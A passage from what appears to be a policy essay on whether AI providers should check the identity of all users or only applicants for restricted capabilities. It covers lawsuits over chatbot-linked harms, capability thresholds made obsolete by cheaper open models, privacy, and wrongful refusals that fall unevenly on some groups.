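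A different suit relies directly on negligent entrustment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", that a human reviewer restored it the next day, and that OpenAI took no action after she reported him. If she is right, the company had the relevant facts and misjudged them, so a stricter check at sign-up would have added little.

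The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, is skeptical of most of her claims. The harm seems emotional rather than physical, and American courts have usually held that the First Amendment bars negligence claims over the content of films, games and other speech. But the post adds that these are "early days" for the law on AI output. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

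The courts may therefore have to decide what a provider must try to learn about its users and what it must do with what it learns. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes such cases as attempts to apply familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. The allegations also suggest that ordinary access can contribute to serious harm, which in the invented example was the assumption that favored checking everyone. However, the warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge and stalking cases came from how people used ChatGPT. An identity check at sign-up would probably have found nothing wrong with either user, though it might have made the Tumbler Ridge ban harder to evade.

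Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks if their findings can be used against them in court, and he argues for regulation before harm occurs. A rule that required certain checks from every provider would at least remove the legal advantage of skipping them.

### Capability lines that go out of date

A capability trigger applies extra scrutiny to access to a particular function or model, and it can become outdated in two ways. The restricted function may become available elsewhere, so the check no longer keeps it from attackers. Or the unrestricted models may improve until they are as dangerous as the one the provider first restricted.

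Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests. They also cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, down from eight. At that rate, they would grow eightfold in a year. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have models like Mythos in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

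Falling costs make the problem worse. An attacker may not need the best model if a cheaper one can make many more attempts for the same money. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is weaker at coding than Claude Opus 5.5 but far cheaper, and anyone can download it.

In the invented example, checking applicants prevents much less harm if refused malicious users have a substitute. Suppose each of them can download a model that allows 60 units of harm, compared with 100 for the guarded function. Checking applicants then leaves 160 + 6.4 × 60 + 2 = 546 units and prevents 256 units of harm instead of 633.6.

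If the people it refuses can find another ordinary model just as useful to them, checking everyone also leaves 546 units and loses all its advantage. Checking everyone because the ordinary model is dangerous therefore makes sense only if comparable models are hard to get or all their providers check their users too.

One reply is that a few months' delay can be very valuable. CSIS wants organizations that use business software to strengthen their defenses within months, and an attacker who gets a similar model later can't exploit a flaw that a defender has fixed by then. But the delay helps only defenders who get access in time, as with the quarantine that Ee and Kraprayoon describe.

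Providers can also change which functions require special approval. Every few months, they could compare each guarded function with the best freely available model and drop the requirement where it no longer keeps much from attackers. They would also have to test each new general model for functions that now need guarding. Customers would find the rules less predictable, and a provider might be tempted to loosen a check for commercial reasons and cite a competitor's model as the excuse. The provider could reduce suspicion that it had done this by publishing the comparison.

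Customer triggers also go out of date, because companies change owners and honest employees leave. A provider usually has to update its records one customer at a time, whereas a new open model can make a capability threshold obsolete for everyone at once.

### Privacy and unequal access

In the invented example, a provider that checks everyone collects identity information from 100,000 people, 98,000 of whom never wanted the advanced function. A data breach could expose all of them. People also ask chatbots about illness, debt, abuse at home and trouble at work, and some would stay away if they had to show a passport first. The calculation leaves these people out because they never reach the check, so it probably understates the burden.

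An outside company could reduce this burden by verifying the document, deleting it and telling the provider only whether the person passed. Checking only identity would also help, because it would produce fewer mistakes than reviewing someone's profession. If the check wrongly refused 0.5% of legitimate users instead of 5%, it would shut out about 500 people instead of 5,000. It would stop fewer malicious users, since they can have valid passports too, but it could help a provider enforce bans and notice when one person has many accounts.

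These are reasonable arguments for a light check, especially if ordinary models become more dangerous. They are weaker for sensitive conversations, because users may worry that someone could connect their questions to their name even if the provider never sees the passport. The benefits also shrink if people can move to a service without the check.

Monitoring raises privacy problems under every design. The woman in the stalking case wants the court to order OpenAI to preserve earlier safety flags and to review reports of abuse promptly. These measures might have protected her, but they also require OpenAI to keep sensitive records about people it suspects, some of them wrongly. Under a capability trigger, a provider can limit the closest monitoring to customers who apply for a restricted capability. The hospital's security team could accept close monitoring of a few accounts while the doctors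 keep their confidentiality.

Wrongful refusals also affect some groups more than others. If a check wrongly refuses 5% of people on average, it could be refusing 23% of one tenth of them and 3% of the rest. That tenth might be people without a current ID, a registered employer or documents in a language the reviewer reads. If the provider checked everyone, about 2,300 people in this group would lose all access. If it checked only applicants, and a tenth of them were in this group, about 46 would lose the function.

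The loss may still be serious for those 46. A security researcher who can't get the function has a harder time building the record that would qualify them for it. Anthropic also limits customers on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans to the first tier of its cybersecurity program, while organizations on its Enterprise plan or developer platform can apply for any tier. A small firm may therefore have to change how it buys Claude before Anthropic will consider its evidence for a higher tier.

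Proofs have to be hard to fake, but a provider can accept kinds that people outside large organizations can supply. It could let an independent researcher offer references from software makers whose flaws they reported, or let them use the function on a test system that can't reach anyone else's network. It could also measure refusal rates separately for individuals, small firms and applicants from different countries. A check that works well on average may be failing one of those groups badly, and the provider can't correct this if it looks only at the overall rate.
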